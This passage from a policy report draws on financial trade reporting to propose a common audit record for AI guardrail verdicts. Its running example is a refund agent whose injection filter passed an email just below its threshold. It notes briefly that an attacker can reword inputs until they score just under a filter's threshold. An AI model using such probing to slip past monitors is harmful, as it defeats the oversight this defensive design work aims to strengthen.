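Each field holds only one name. If a trader and an algorithm both influenced how the firm carried out a trade, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set beforehand. Fixed criteria stop the firm from choosing whom to blame afterwards, but the report still leaves out the other participant. If a gate refers a refund to a manager, the AI record should have room to name both.

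MiFIR reports also cover only completed transactions. If the firm's own risk controls had stopped the purchase, there would have been no report. An AI record with the same design would omit every refund that a gate refused.

### Swap data that nobody could search

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress required firms to report swaps to databases called swap data repositories, but the reports had no common format. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, wanted to spot positions large enough to destabilise the market. One example was the position held by the "London Whale", a JPMorgan Chase trader whose credit derivatives lost the bank more than $6 billion in 2012.

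Large dealers began reporting around the start of 2013. That March, CFTC commissioner O'Malia (2013) said in *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank* that the data was unusable and that staff "currently cannot find the London Whale in the current data files".

O'Malia blamed the rules, which listed the information to report but not the format. More than 70 dealers each used the names and codes from their own internal systems, so the CFTC received each type of swap in more than 70 formats. One dealer might have written a swap's maturity as "5Y" and another as a date. Even accurate records could therefore be impossible to combine.

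The rules also required too much data. Each swap had more than a thousand data fields, many of them empty, while MiFIR uses only 65. The CFTC's programs crashed when loading a few thousand swaps a day.

The problem remained a year later. O'Malia (2014), in *Disruptive Data*, described how staff searched for a swap by opening the website of each of the four repositories, entering the search terms and scrolling through more than 200 columns. Producing the CFTC's weekly market summary took two full-time economists. The repositories also validated reports inconsistently, so one might accept a report that another would reject.

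O'Malia was criticising colleagues for rushing the rules and may have put the case strongly. The CFTC's old computers and small staff also contributed to the problem. But the agency's later actions support his diagnosis. In August 2013, after the dealers had already built their reporting systems, its staff issued standard definitions for 30 data elements of credit default swaps, the type of contract behind the London Whale's losses, and planned three more phases of about 30 elements each.

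The EU's AI Act could lead to the same result, since the draft standards for its logging duty leave the format to each provider.

### Two reports of one contract

The EU has a separate law for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Since February 2014, the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) has required both parties to a derivative to report it to a trade repository, a company that checks the reports and passes them on to the authorities. ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026) gives a total of 13.8 billion events, such as new contracts, changes and terminations.

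The repository first tries to pair the two reports. As Cappitech, which sells reporting software, explains, two reports are a pair if they contain the same trade identifier and the same two parties. The repository then checks whether the details match. Suppose a bank and a fund report the same swap like this:

```
                    BANK'S REPORT     FUND'S REPORT
reporting party     bank's LEI        fund's LEI
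other party         fund's LEI        bank's LEI
trade identifier    00718             718
amount              €10,000,000       €10,000,000
maturity            2031-03-12        2031-03-15
```

The reports don't pair because the fund's software removed the two zeros from the identifier. The repository therefore appears to hold two contracts, each with one report missing. Once the fund corrects the identifier, the reports pair, and the comparison shows that the two parties disagree about when the contract ends.

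In MiFIR reports, ESMA repeatedly found exchange codes that had lost their leading zeros on one side. It also found trades whose two reported times differed by about an hour, which it attributed to badly set clocks. Either fault could easily occur in AI logs. For example, if Vendor B's gate and the payment company both stored the refund's identifier but one stored it as a number, dropping its leading zeros, an automatic comparison would fail.

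Two-sided reporting is the remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose for missing records, in compulsory form. If the fund forgets to report, the bank's unpaired report exposes the gap. But the method has limits that would also apply to AI:

- If both parties leave the contract out, there is nothing to pair.
- If one party is outside the EU, it has no duty to report under EMIR, so the other party's report has no counterpart.
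- A party may delegate its reporting to someone else. If the bank writes both reports, they will probably agree, but the second adds little evidence.
- A mismatch doesn't show which party made the mistake. ESMA notes that regulators often have to contact both, sometimes in two countries.

### Slow progress on pairing and matching

The public first learned how well two-sided reporting worked when EMIR had been in force for about five years, after journalists obtained the figures for February 2019 through a freedom of information request. A-Team Insight reported that 86% of trades paired but that the matching rate was only 40%. According to FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*, this was better than some in the market had feared but still raised doubts about whether two-sided reporting was worthwhile.

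Later figures show the share of reports that paired:

| Date | Paired |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | 40% |
| January 2021 | 53% |
| May 2024 | about 64% |
| End of 2024 | nearly 80% |
| End of 2025 | about 88% to 90% |

The first two figures come from Cappitech, citing ESMA, and the next two from S&P Global (2025), which also sells reporting services. The last follows from ESMA's estimate that 10% to 12% of reports were unpaired. The apparent fall from 86% in 2019 to 40% in 2020 probably reflects a change in what ESMA counted, since such a large real decline in one year seems unlikely. The series has a gap because ESMA's third and fourth annual reports gave no percentages (Cappitech, *ESMA 4th annual data quality report*).

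ESMA credits much of the recent improvement to new rules that took effect in 2024. The rules introduced a single ISO 20022 format for all repositories and a global code for derivatives that have no ISIN. For the first ten years of mandatory reporting, firms had reported to different repositories in different layouts.

Repositories rejected about 20% of reports when the new rules began and 1% to 2.5% by February 2025, according to ESMA's *Webinar 2024 Report on quality and use of data presentation* (2025). Firms had to upgrade the records of 12 million existing derivatives, about 36% of the total. Automatic rejection helps because the firm learns of a mistake almost at once, while it can still find the right value. Otherwise, the mistake might go unnoticed until an investigator opened the record years later.

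A rejected report that nobody corrects is a missing report, so MiFIR requires firms to look for these cases and tell the regulator about them. Format checks also can't detect a wrong value in the right format, such as a maturity date that is three days late. The new rules didn't ensure that firms supplied every value either. The share of derivatives without a current valuation rose to more than 25% in the second quarter of 2025, before falling to about 10%.

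In late 2024, ESMA also asked 18 national regulators to contact 86 firms about 228 reporting problems. A year later, the number of faulty records had fallen by at least half for 149 of these problems (65%). Fines appear to have played a small part. In 2024, national regulators took only two formal measures over EMIR reporting, with fines totalling €90,000. The campaign overlapped with the new format, so their effects are hard to separate.

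Pairing two records is also easier than getting their details to match. ESMA's latest report gives no overall matching rate for derivatives, but it does for a related scheme that covers securities loans and similar deals. Over 2024 and 2025, roughly 50% to 64% of that scheme's records failed to match on the details of the loan, and about 65% to 78% failed to match on the collateral, the assets that the borrower pledges as security. ESMA says this is partly because the collateral can change during the loan and the two parties may update their records at different times.

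An AI system would have similar trouble with fields that change or depend on judgment. The shop and the payment company should easily agree on an amount and a time, but they might never agree on whether a refund was suspicious.

During the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023, national regulators used EMIR data almost daily to follow the derivatives markets. But the European Central Bank still finds the data's poor quality a significant obstacle to making full use of it.

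### The cost of separate rulebooks

EU lawmakers wrote MiFIR, EMIR and the rules for securities loans separately, so firms may report one transaction several times under different definitions. In July 2026, ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* recommended replacing these schemes with a single framework in which firms "report once" and authorities share the data. A summary by the law firm Linklaters, *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*, puts the net savings at up to €1 billion a year.

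That estimate depends on a design that nobody has yet worked out in detail. But the duplication exists, and AI rules are moving toward it too. A provider could soon face one set of fields for its logs under the AI Act, another for incident reports and a third from its sector's regulator. It would be much cheaper to agree on the shared fields before companies build three systems.

ESMA also wants to keep only information that authorities use. Linklaters reports that, in the meantime, ESMA proposes that national regulators stop taking action over mistakes in some of the less important of the 65 MiFIR fields.

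### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Reports of completed trades leave out most market activity. O'Malia noted in 2014 that only 8% of order messages on US futures exchanges led to a trade, so a regulator who looked only at trades missed about 90% of the activity.

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Each exchange had its own records, and US securities regulators took almost five months to publish a full account. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of every order for US-listed shares and options, including changes and cancellations. The database links an order's records as it passes from one firm to another.

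The SEC approved the detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, brokers began reporting in 2020, and the system was fully in place only in 2024, 14 years after the crash. The plan estimated that the database would cost at most $55 million a year to run, but by 2025 its annual budget was close to $250 million. In July 2025, a federal appeals court set aside the SEC's arrangement for dividing the costs between exchanges and brokers.

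The plan initially allowed firms an error rate of up to 5% and gave them until the third day after a trade to correct mistakes. In a database that receives billions of records a day, even a much lower rate leaves many errors. Common definitions and correction deadlines were therefore as important here as in Europe.

The strongest objections concerned personal data. Under the original design, one successful hacker could have obtained investors' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. Critics also argued that the government should not track the investments of people it didn't suspect of anything. The SEC dropped social security numbers and full birth dates in 2020, and in February 2025 it exempted firms from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most US investors. Regulators can still trace one investor's orders through a coded identifier and ask the broker for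 the name when they have a reason to.

AI operators could use the same arrangement, storing a coded identifier in the decision record and the customer's name elsewhere. The prompts would be harder to protect, because a customer's message to a chatbot may reveal much more than an order for 500 shares does.

### Alerts that a bank decides not to report

Banks' anti-money-laundering systems are the closest thing in finance to an AI safety check. The bank's software scores transactions and flags any that look suspicious. An employee then investigates and decides whether to send the authorities a suspicious activity report. In the United States, a bank generally has 30 days to file the report and must keep a copy for five years.

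Suppose the shop's $4,800 refund goes to a newly opened account, and the recipient's bank raises an alert. An employee decides that a refund from a shop is normal and closes the alert. If the account later turns out to belong to a criminal gang, an investigator will want to know who closed the alert and why.

US guidance on recording decisions about whether to file a suspicious activity report has become more relaxed. The manual that federal bank examiners use encourages banks to document their reasons for filing or not filing, but doesn't require a particular form. In October 2025, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and the main banking regulators clarified that they neither require nor expect a bank to document a decision not to file. If a bank does so, a short statement will usually be enough.

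This is a reasonable way to save labour when most alerts are harmless and an employee has to write up each one. The argument is weaker for an automated check, which can record "allow", a score and a policy version automatically. The argument applies better to human approvals in AI systems, because a manager who must justify 200 routine refunds a day will probably start pasting in the same sentence.

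Low-scoring transactions can also be suspicious, so banks commonly test their alert thresholds by examining a sample of transactions that scored just below them. If many of these are suspicious, the threshold is too high. The shop could do the same with emails that scored between 0.60 and 0.70, and might find the one that led to the refund. This requires Vendor A's filter to record the scores of the emails it allows.

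The examiners' manual also treats the decision to file as a subjective judgment. Under the manual, examiners should focus on whether the bank has a sound process, and should not criticise a bank that followed its process and decided against filing, unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. An AI auditor could take the same approach to borderline verdicts, such as whether a customer's angry email amounts to a threat.

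### What works only with a central regulator

Nobody collects AI verdicts the way regulators collect trades, and some of finance's methods depend on such a collector. A repository can reject a faulty report because firms must submit their reports to it. It can match two reports of the same trade because both parties must file, and regulators in different countries can compare the results. ESMA could single out 86 firms for attention because it could see everyone's errors. Without a collector, an invalid record from the shop's filter may go unread on the shop's own server for years.

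The shop and its payment company could arrange a small version of this themselves by exchanging refund lists every night and looking for entries that appear on only one list. An AI gateway could also reject any record that lacks a policy version. But a contract would bind only the companies that signed it, and the shop would have little leverage over a payment company that saw no benefit in taking part.

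Writing clear records doesn't require a central body to collect them. Any standards body could define a closed list of verdicts, separate codes for "unknown" and "not applicable", and check names that nobody may reuse. The existing LEI would be enough to identify the companies involved. These measures cost less than a central database and would have prevented most of the confusion in the CFTC's swap data.

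MiFIR also requires firms to check their own reporting by comparing their traders' records with samples of the reports that reached the regulator. If the regulator provides no samples, firms compare those records with the reports they sent. The shop could run the same test on its refunds, but an outsider would have little reason to trust the result unless someone other than the shop chose the sample or repeated the test.

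## A common decision record, and the case for and against it

Most formats have one word for allowing an action and another for stopping it, and a program can easily translate those two between formats. The other outcomes of a safety check are harder to translate. In this table, a dash marks an outcome for which the format has no obvious value.

| Format | Go ahead, stop | Change | Warn | Ask a person | Check did not run | Would have blocked |
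|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry draft 3233 | allow, deny | modify | warn | – | – | audit, perhaps |
| OpenTelemetry proposal 5098 | allow, block | – | warn | ask | – | allow, with a matching rule |
| AIREP | release, block | redact | – | escalate_to_human | – | block, then a record that the action ran |
| SARIF | pass, fail | – | fail, with a lower severity | review | notApplicable, but only for irrelevant rules | fail |
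| OCSF | allowed, denied | modified | observed, "Alert" | – | "Error", perhaps | observed, "Detected" |
| Bedrock | NONE, GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED | GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED | – | – | – | NONE, with `detected` true |
| Model Armor | NO_MATCH_FOUND, MATCH_FOUND | – | – | – | PARTIAL or FAILURE, in a separate field | MATCH_FOUND |
| Docker | allow, deny | – | – | three approval values | a code for a failed evaluation | deny, in audit mode |
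| Shaw's gate | ALLOW, DENY | – | – | REQUIRE_APPROVAL | a gap marker | DENY, with effective ALLOW |

"Warn" is ambiguous because it doesn't record what happened next. In one product, a warning may be a log entry that nobody sees before the refund goes through. In another, an employee may have to click a button first, which makes the warning a request for approval. eeee2345 left open whether "warn" and "ask" should remain separate values in the threat-detection proposal. A common list could do without "warn". If the action went ahead without needing approval, the verdict was "allow", and a reason code can note the warning. If somebody had to approve it, theverdict was a referral to a person.

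Asking a person involves two decisions, possibly hours apart, so it needs two records with a shared identifier. The first records the check's decision to refer the refund, and the second records the manager's decision to approve or refuse it. Translating SARIF's `review` as "ask a person" would also be slightly wrong, because `review` means the tool couldn't test the rule, whereas a refund gate may ask a person because it tested the amount and found it too high.

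A translation also has to keep "not run" separate from a pass, as Model Armor does. Google Cloud's *Class SanitizationResult (0.4.0)* defines `FAILURE` to mean that every filter failed or was skipped. Google Cloud also gives the responsible-AI filter's result its own execution state, and the result can include a message explaining why the filter didn't run. Shaw's gate does the same for individual rules. If the store that counts an agent's recent calls is down, the gate may still decide for some agents, but it marks the affected rules "not evaluated" instead of passed.

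However, a check that has crashed can't write its own record, so the software that called it has to. In Shaw's study, the client library writes a gap marker to disk before letting an unchecked call run.

A record that a check "would have blocked" an action must include the check's mode as well as its verdict and the enforcement action, because a "block" verdict followed by a payment could mean a planned test, a manager's override or a broken gate.

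### The fields

*Auditable Agents* (2026) offers a way to decide which fields a record needs. If the schema lacks a field that a rule depends on, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rule, no matter how many events are recorded. For example, an auditor can't check whether an agent obeyed "this tool needs prior approval" if the records have no field for approvals.

The minimum record below is this report's own synthesis, and no standards body has adopted or tested it. Each field answers a question from an investigation, and the last column gives a case that supports including it.

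| Field | Content | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|
| `schema` | version of this list of fields | OpenTelemetry's renamed token field |
| `record_id`, `request_id` | one identifier for the record and one that all checks on the request share, both stored as text | derivative reports that failed to pair after losing their leading zeros |
| `time` | UTC, to the millisecond | car recorders, whose one-second times can hide how long a driver had to react |
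| `checked` | input, tool call or output, with a fingerprint of the content | Microsoft's guardrail code |
| `checker` | company, product and exact version, or a person's role | OpenAI's alias for its latest classifier |
| `policy` | name, and a fingerprint of the rules and settings in force | the AWS filter whose threshold changed under the same identifier |
| `value`, `scale`, `threshold` | the number tested, what it measures, and the limit | Azure's severities and OpenAI's probabilities |
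| `verdict` | allow, block, change, refer or none | the closed list of occurrences for automated cars |
| `mode` | enforce or monitor | Docker's enforcement mode |
| `action` | proceeded, stopped, changed, held or unknown | the effective decision in Shaw's gate |
| `reason` | a code from a fixed list | the car recorder's reasons for handing over control |
| `trace_id`, `span_id` | the matching step in the trace | Open Policy Agent's decision log |
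| `vendor_value` | the product's own word for its verdict | the raw severities that any-guardrail keeps |

Several formats already have some of the less common fields. Solozobov's survey includes Faramesh, a control system for agents that records the policy version with each PERMIT, DEFER or DENY decision. It also includes a proposed format for clinical AI that has fields for the model's version, fingerprint and confidence.

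Microsoft's Python code comes closer to the whole list. It has fields for the version of the check, the version of the policy, a decision code and a fingerprint of the input. But a developer has to fill in only two fields, the kind of content and the decision, so two products could both use it and produce very different records. In the minimum record, every field is compulsory. A vendor with nothing to enter uses a code such as `not_applicable` or `unknown`, as investment firms do for a missing price.

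The reason also needs a fixed list of codes. Bedrock returns an `actionReason`, but AWS defines it only as text giving the reason for the action, so a program can't reliably count how many requests a guardrail blocked for each reason. When the verdict is "none", the codes should at least distinguish a check that was off, one that crashed, one that timed out and one that had too little information to decide.

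The `value` field can hold numbers other than a classifier's score. Vendor B's gate has no score, but it compares the refund amount with a limit, so its record should contain that amount, $4,800. Without the amount, nobody could use the gate's records to test the shop's claim that it stopped every refund above $500.

The list does not include prompts, model outputs or signatures. Signatures and hash chains protect records in storage, and an operator can add them without changing what the fields mean.

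### The refund, completed

For the refund of $4,800, the three vendors would write these records (the versions and identifiers are invented, and the fingerprints are shortened):

```
FIELD         VENDOR A              VENDOR B             VENDOR C
schema        1                     1                    1
record_id     a-5501                b-0912               c-7730
request_id    r-020417              r-020417             r-020417
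date          2026-03-12            2026-03-12           2026-03-12
time (UTC)    09:14:00.160          09:14:02.030         09:14:04.110
checked       input 9c1e            tool call 44d0       output e07b
checker       A, injection 3.2      B, gate 1.8          C, card filter 2.5
policy        injection 51aa        refund-limit d27f    mask-cards 08b3
value         0.62                  4800                 1
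scale         confidence, 0 to 1    US dollars           card numbers found
threshold     block at 0.70         block above 500      change at 1
verdict       allow                 block                change
mode          enforce               monitor              enforce
action        proceeded             proceeded            changed
reason        below_threshold       over_limit           personal_data
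trace_id      4bf9                  4bf9                 4bf9
span_id       01                    04                   07
vendor_value  pass                  deny                 redacted
```

The investigator can now answer three of the four original questions with one search for `r-020417`. Vendor B's gate returned a verdict against the refund. It applied the policy with the fingerprint d27f, which the investigator can find if the shop has archived its policies. The gate was in monitor mode, so the system did not act on the verdict and the refund proceeded.

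The fourth question, whether anything is missing, still needs evidence from outside these records. A separate list of the checks each kind of request must pass would reveal a filter that stopped running, but only the payment company's ledger would reveal a refund that bypassed all three vendors.

The shared `request_id` also prevents double counting. In Shaw's tests of the client library, 65 calls produced two records each when the gate was slow to answer. The client wrote one record when it stopped waiting, and the gate wrote another when it eventually decided. An auditor who counted records rather than distinct request IDs would report 65 calls too many.

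The records don't show who left the gate in monitor mode, which takes a separate record of the change in settings. Ojewale and colleagues propose a record for waivers that lists the person responsible, the reason, what the waiver covers, and any limits on it. The shop could write a waiver with an end date when it starts testing the gate. If the test was due to finish on March 1, the investigator would know that enforcement was still off on March 12 because somebody had forgotten to turn it on.

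### What it costs to record every verdict

Suppose a company handles 10 million requests a day, each request goes through three checks, and each check produces a one-kilobyte record. The company writes 30 gigabytes of records a day, or about 5.5 terabytes over six months. Storing that much would take $110 to $165 a month at two or three cents per gigabyte, roughly what large cloud providers have charged for ordinary storage. Backups and a searchable index could multiply the bill several times, but it would still be small for a company with that much traffic. Solozobov's full records, at 5 to 20 kilobytes each, would raise the six-month total to between 27 and 110 terabytes.

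Writing the records fast enough is harder. Thirty million records a day is an average of 347 a second. Shaw's gate, which waits for each record to reach the disk before answering, sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer while keeping 99% of answers within half a second. At that speed the company would need at least six separate chains of records, and more at busy times. Shaw measured this on a laptop, so a server might do much better. If only payments had to wait for the disk, and 1% of requests involved a payment, the gate would have to save only about one record a second before answering.

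Recording only blocks would take far less storage, but it would hide the filter's most important failures, the attacks it misses. Suppose that 10,000 of the day's 10 million requests contain an attack, and that Vendor A's filter blocks 8,000 of these along with 1,000 harmless requests. A log of blocks would take 9 megabytes instead of 10 gigabytes. An auditor could review the 9,000 blocked requests and find that 89% of the blocks were correct, but could not discover that the filter had missed 20% of the attacks. If the filter later became less sensitive, the log would get shorter, which the auditor might mistake for an improvement.

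Even if every verdict is recorded, somebody still has to find the missed attacks. A random sample of 10,000 allowed requests would contain about two of them. The scores make the search more efficient. If 1,500 of the 2,000 missed attacks are among 50,000 requests that scored between 0.60 and 0.70, a random sample of 1,000 from that range would contain about 30. Banks test the thresholds of their money-laundering alerts in a similar way. Reviewers need the text of the sampled requests, though, so the company would have to store some prompts for at least a short time.

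### Personal data

Storing more about each request appears to conflict with data-protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A customer can also ask a company to erase their data, although the company may keep what it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. From December 2027, the provider of the hiring agent could cite the AI Act's logging duty. The shop has no such duty for its refund agent, so it would need another justification, such as a likely dispute over the payment.

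The best reply to the privacy objection is to leave the checked content out of the record. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes a prototype that filters what an AI assistant can see on a user's shared screen. Its log keeps the policy decisions and the actions taken but no text from the screen, speech or notifications. Microsoft's guardrail code also leaves out inputs and outputs unless the developer chooses to record them.

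Short or predictable text can still be guessed from its fingerprint. Abak mentions keyed fingerprints as a possible remedy, although AIREP's fields use plain ones. The shop would compute each fingerprint from the email and a secret key, so an outsider without the key couldn't test a guess. If each customer had a separate key, the shop could respond to an erasure request by deleting the email and the key. The verdict would remain in the totals, but nobody, not even an investigator, could then use the fingerprint to match it to an email.

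The records can still do harm. If a filter refers a message to a person with the reason `self_harm`, it has recorded something very private about the customer, even if the record contains none of the message. Abak also warns that stable identifiers allow people to link records across systems and over time, so the shop should use a new `request_id` for each request rather than a permanent one for each customer. It also has to restrict who can read the records, and a customer who distrusts the shop has good reason to want them deleted early.

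Employees have a similar complaint, since the records show how often and how quickly each manager approves refunds. Ojewale and colleagues argue that audit logs should not become an excuse to monitor workers or users, and that access to the logs should itself leave a record. Putting the manager's role in the common record instead of a name would help, as long as the shop keeps the name where an investigator can get it.

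### Secrets, attackers and lawsuits

If an attacker knows that the filter blocks at 0.70 and can see the score of each attempt, they can reword an email until it scores 0.69. This is a good reason to hide scores from users, but not to omit them from the record. Agent Policy Specification's *PolicyDecision*, a proposed format for the result of a policy check, lets a product omit the reason for a refusal when security requires it. That is sensible for the reply to a user, but if the shop logs the same reply as its audit record, the investigator loses the reason too. The shop should save the full record first, then remove the sensitive fields from the reply.

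Someone could still steal the records. A company worried about this could keep thresholds in a more restricted store and put only the policy's fingerprint in the ordinary log. Even without the records, an attacker can learn roughly where a threshold is by trial and error, so keeping it secret is more likely to slow an attack than to prevent it.

Vendors may regard their classifiers and detection rules as trade secrets, but the minimum record contains neither. Its fingerprint identifies a policy without revealing the text, and the customer often chooses the threshold. Without access to the classifier, an auditor can check the verdict against the threshold, but not the score itself. *Brain API* similarly claims that an auditor can verify its decision records without the engine, the policies or the original inputs.

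For more sensitive details, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company share a signed pointer, which gives a record's location and identifier along with a few harmless fields. An auditor could confirm that the record exists and fits with the others, then ask for permission to read the rest, though the company could refuse.

The legal objection is the hardest to answer. A record with the values `block`, `monitor` and `proceeded` would be very useful to a lawyer suing the shop, because it proves that the payment went through after the shop's own software had returned a verdict of `block`. Car makers raised the same worry about their recorders. Good records can also help a defendant by showing that an employee followed the policy, but the companies with the worst practices have the least reason to keep them voluntarily, because they have the most to lose.

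A common record could also discourage testing. Running a new gate in monitor mode is good practice, and AWS recommends it. If courts treated every "would have blocked" entry as proof of negligence, companies might skip the test or stop recording its results. A waiver with a reason and an end date would help distinguish a two-week trial from a gate that nobody ever switched to blocking. Aviation limits the use of some recordings against individual crew members. A similar rule could protect the employee who signs the waiver, but it should not protect the shop from a claim by a customer who lost money.

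### Too early, or only for show

Agents change quickly, and a list of verdicts from 2026 could be out of date by 2029. OpenTelemetry's contributors hadn't even agreed on whether to call a check a guardrail. A bad standard is also hard to remove once many products depend on it.

But waiting has drawbacks too. US swap dealers built their reporting systems before the regulator issued standard definitions, and the early data was almost useless. A reasonable compromise is to fix a few meanings now and leave room for the rest. AIREP does this with a closed set of core fields and a separate area for extensions, which can add information but can't raise a record's level of assurance. Ojewale and colleagues propose a similar core with additional requirements for each sector. In the minimum record, `vendor_value` preserves any distinction that the five verdicts lose, so a later version could add a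 sixth verdict and convert old records.

Extensions can also defeat the purpose of a common record. If vendors put the threshold in one extension and the mode in another, they will all comply with the standard, but an auditor will still have to read each vendor's manual. The core therefore has to include the facts that an investigator always needs.

A common verdict wouldn't have to impose a common policy, though some worry that it would. One shop can block refunds above $500 and another above $5,000, and both can record `block`. Each record would include the limit, so the difference would be easier to see.

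Companies might also collect the records and never read them. Anthropic's transcripts recorded its January break-in, but nobody noticed for about seven months. Ojewale and colleagues call for field experiments on whether audit trails change how companies behave, which suggests that the evidence is still limited.

*Auditable Agents* proposes two measures that could expose this. The first is the share of a company's rules for which an auditor can tell from its records whether the rule was followed. If the shop has 20 rules for its agent and the auditor can do this for 12 of them, the share is 60%. The second is the delay between a violation and its discovery, which matters more because a company could score well on the first measure and still ignore its logs. Zhao and colleagues would also have an auditor name the missing record whenever a claim can't be decided. Publishing these results would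 make it harder for a company to present a large archive as a useful one.

### Who could require it

Vendors could adopt the record voluntarily, customers or insurers could insist on it, or the law could encourage or require it.

| Route | Would it cover the refund agent? | Who would check the records? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary convention | if all three vendors adopt it | nobody in particular | vendors can leave fields empty |
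| Procurement | if the shop puts it in its contracts | the customer | small customers have little leverage |
| Insurance | if the shop buys cover that requires it | the insurer, probably after a claim | it protects the insurer's interests first |
| European harmonised standard | no, because the agent isn't high-risk | national regulators | the drafts leave the format open |
| Regulator's mandate | if the law covers agents that can spend money | the regulator | new legislation is slow |

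A voluntary convention is the quickest way to settle field names and meanings. The risk-software company Kovrr argues that with standard traces, a customer needs one parser instead of one for each source, and can move its evidence between tools. This gives vendors a commercial reason to agree on field names, but much less reason to fill in a field such as `mode`, which might show that a customer's protection was off.

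A large customer can demand more. In 2023, after hackers broke into US government email accounts, Microsoft agreed to give its cloud customers more security logs at no extra charge, following discussions with the US cybersecurity agency. A government or a big bank could similarly refuse to buy a guardrail that doesn't record its policy version. Smaller customers would benefit too if the vendor made the change for everyone. The shop alone probably couldn't achieve this, and a contract with Vendor B wouldn't oblige the payment company to share its ledger.

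Insurers have a direct interest in the record. If the shop claims for the lost $4,800, its insurer will want to know whether the gate was enforcing its limit. The insurer could offer a lower premium to companies that keep complete records, or refuse to pay claims when records are missing. But an insurer's concern is who should bear a loss, so it may care little about harms that lead to no claim, such as a filter blocking harmless messages from one group of customers.

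The European standards would be the easiest legal route, because work on them is already under way. A later edition could make the minimum record a compulsory format for safety checks. Even then, the AI Act would apply it to the hiring agent but not the refund agent.

Only a mandate could reach both and also require outside parties, such as payment companies, to supply the second record that makes omissions visible. The mandate would work best if its requirements depended on what an agent can do, such as spend money, send messages or delete files. Regulators could require a daily count of requests, verdicts and checks that didn't run, and ask for the underlying records when the counts don't add up. They wouldn't have to collect 30 million records a day from each large company.
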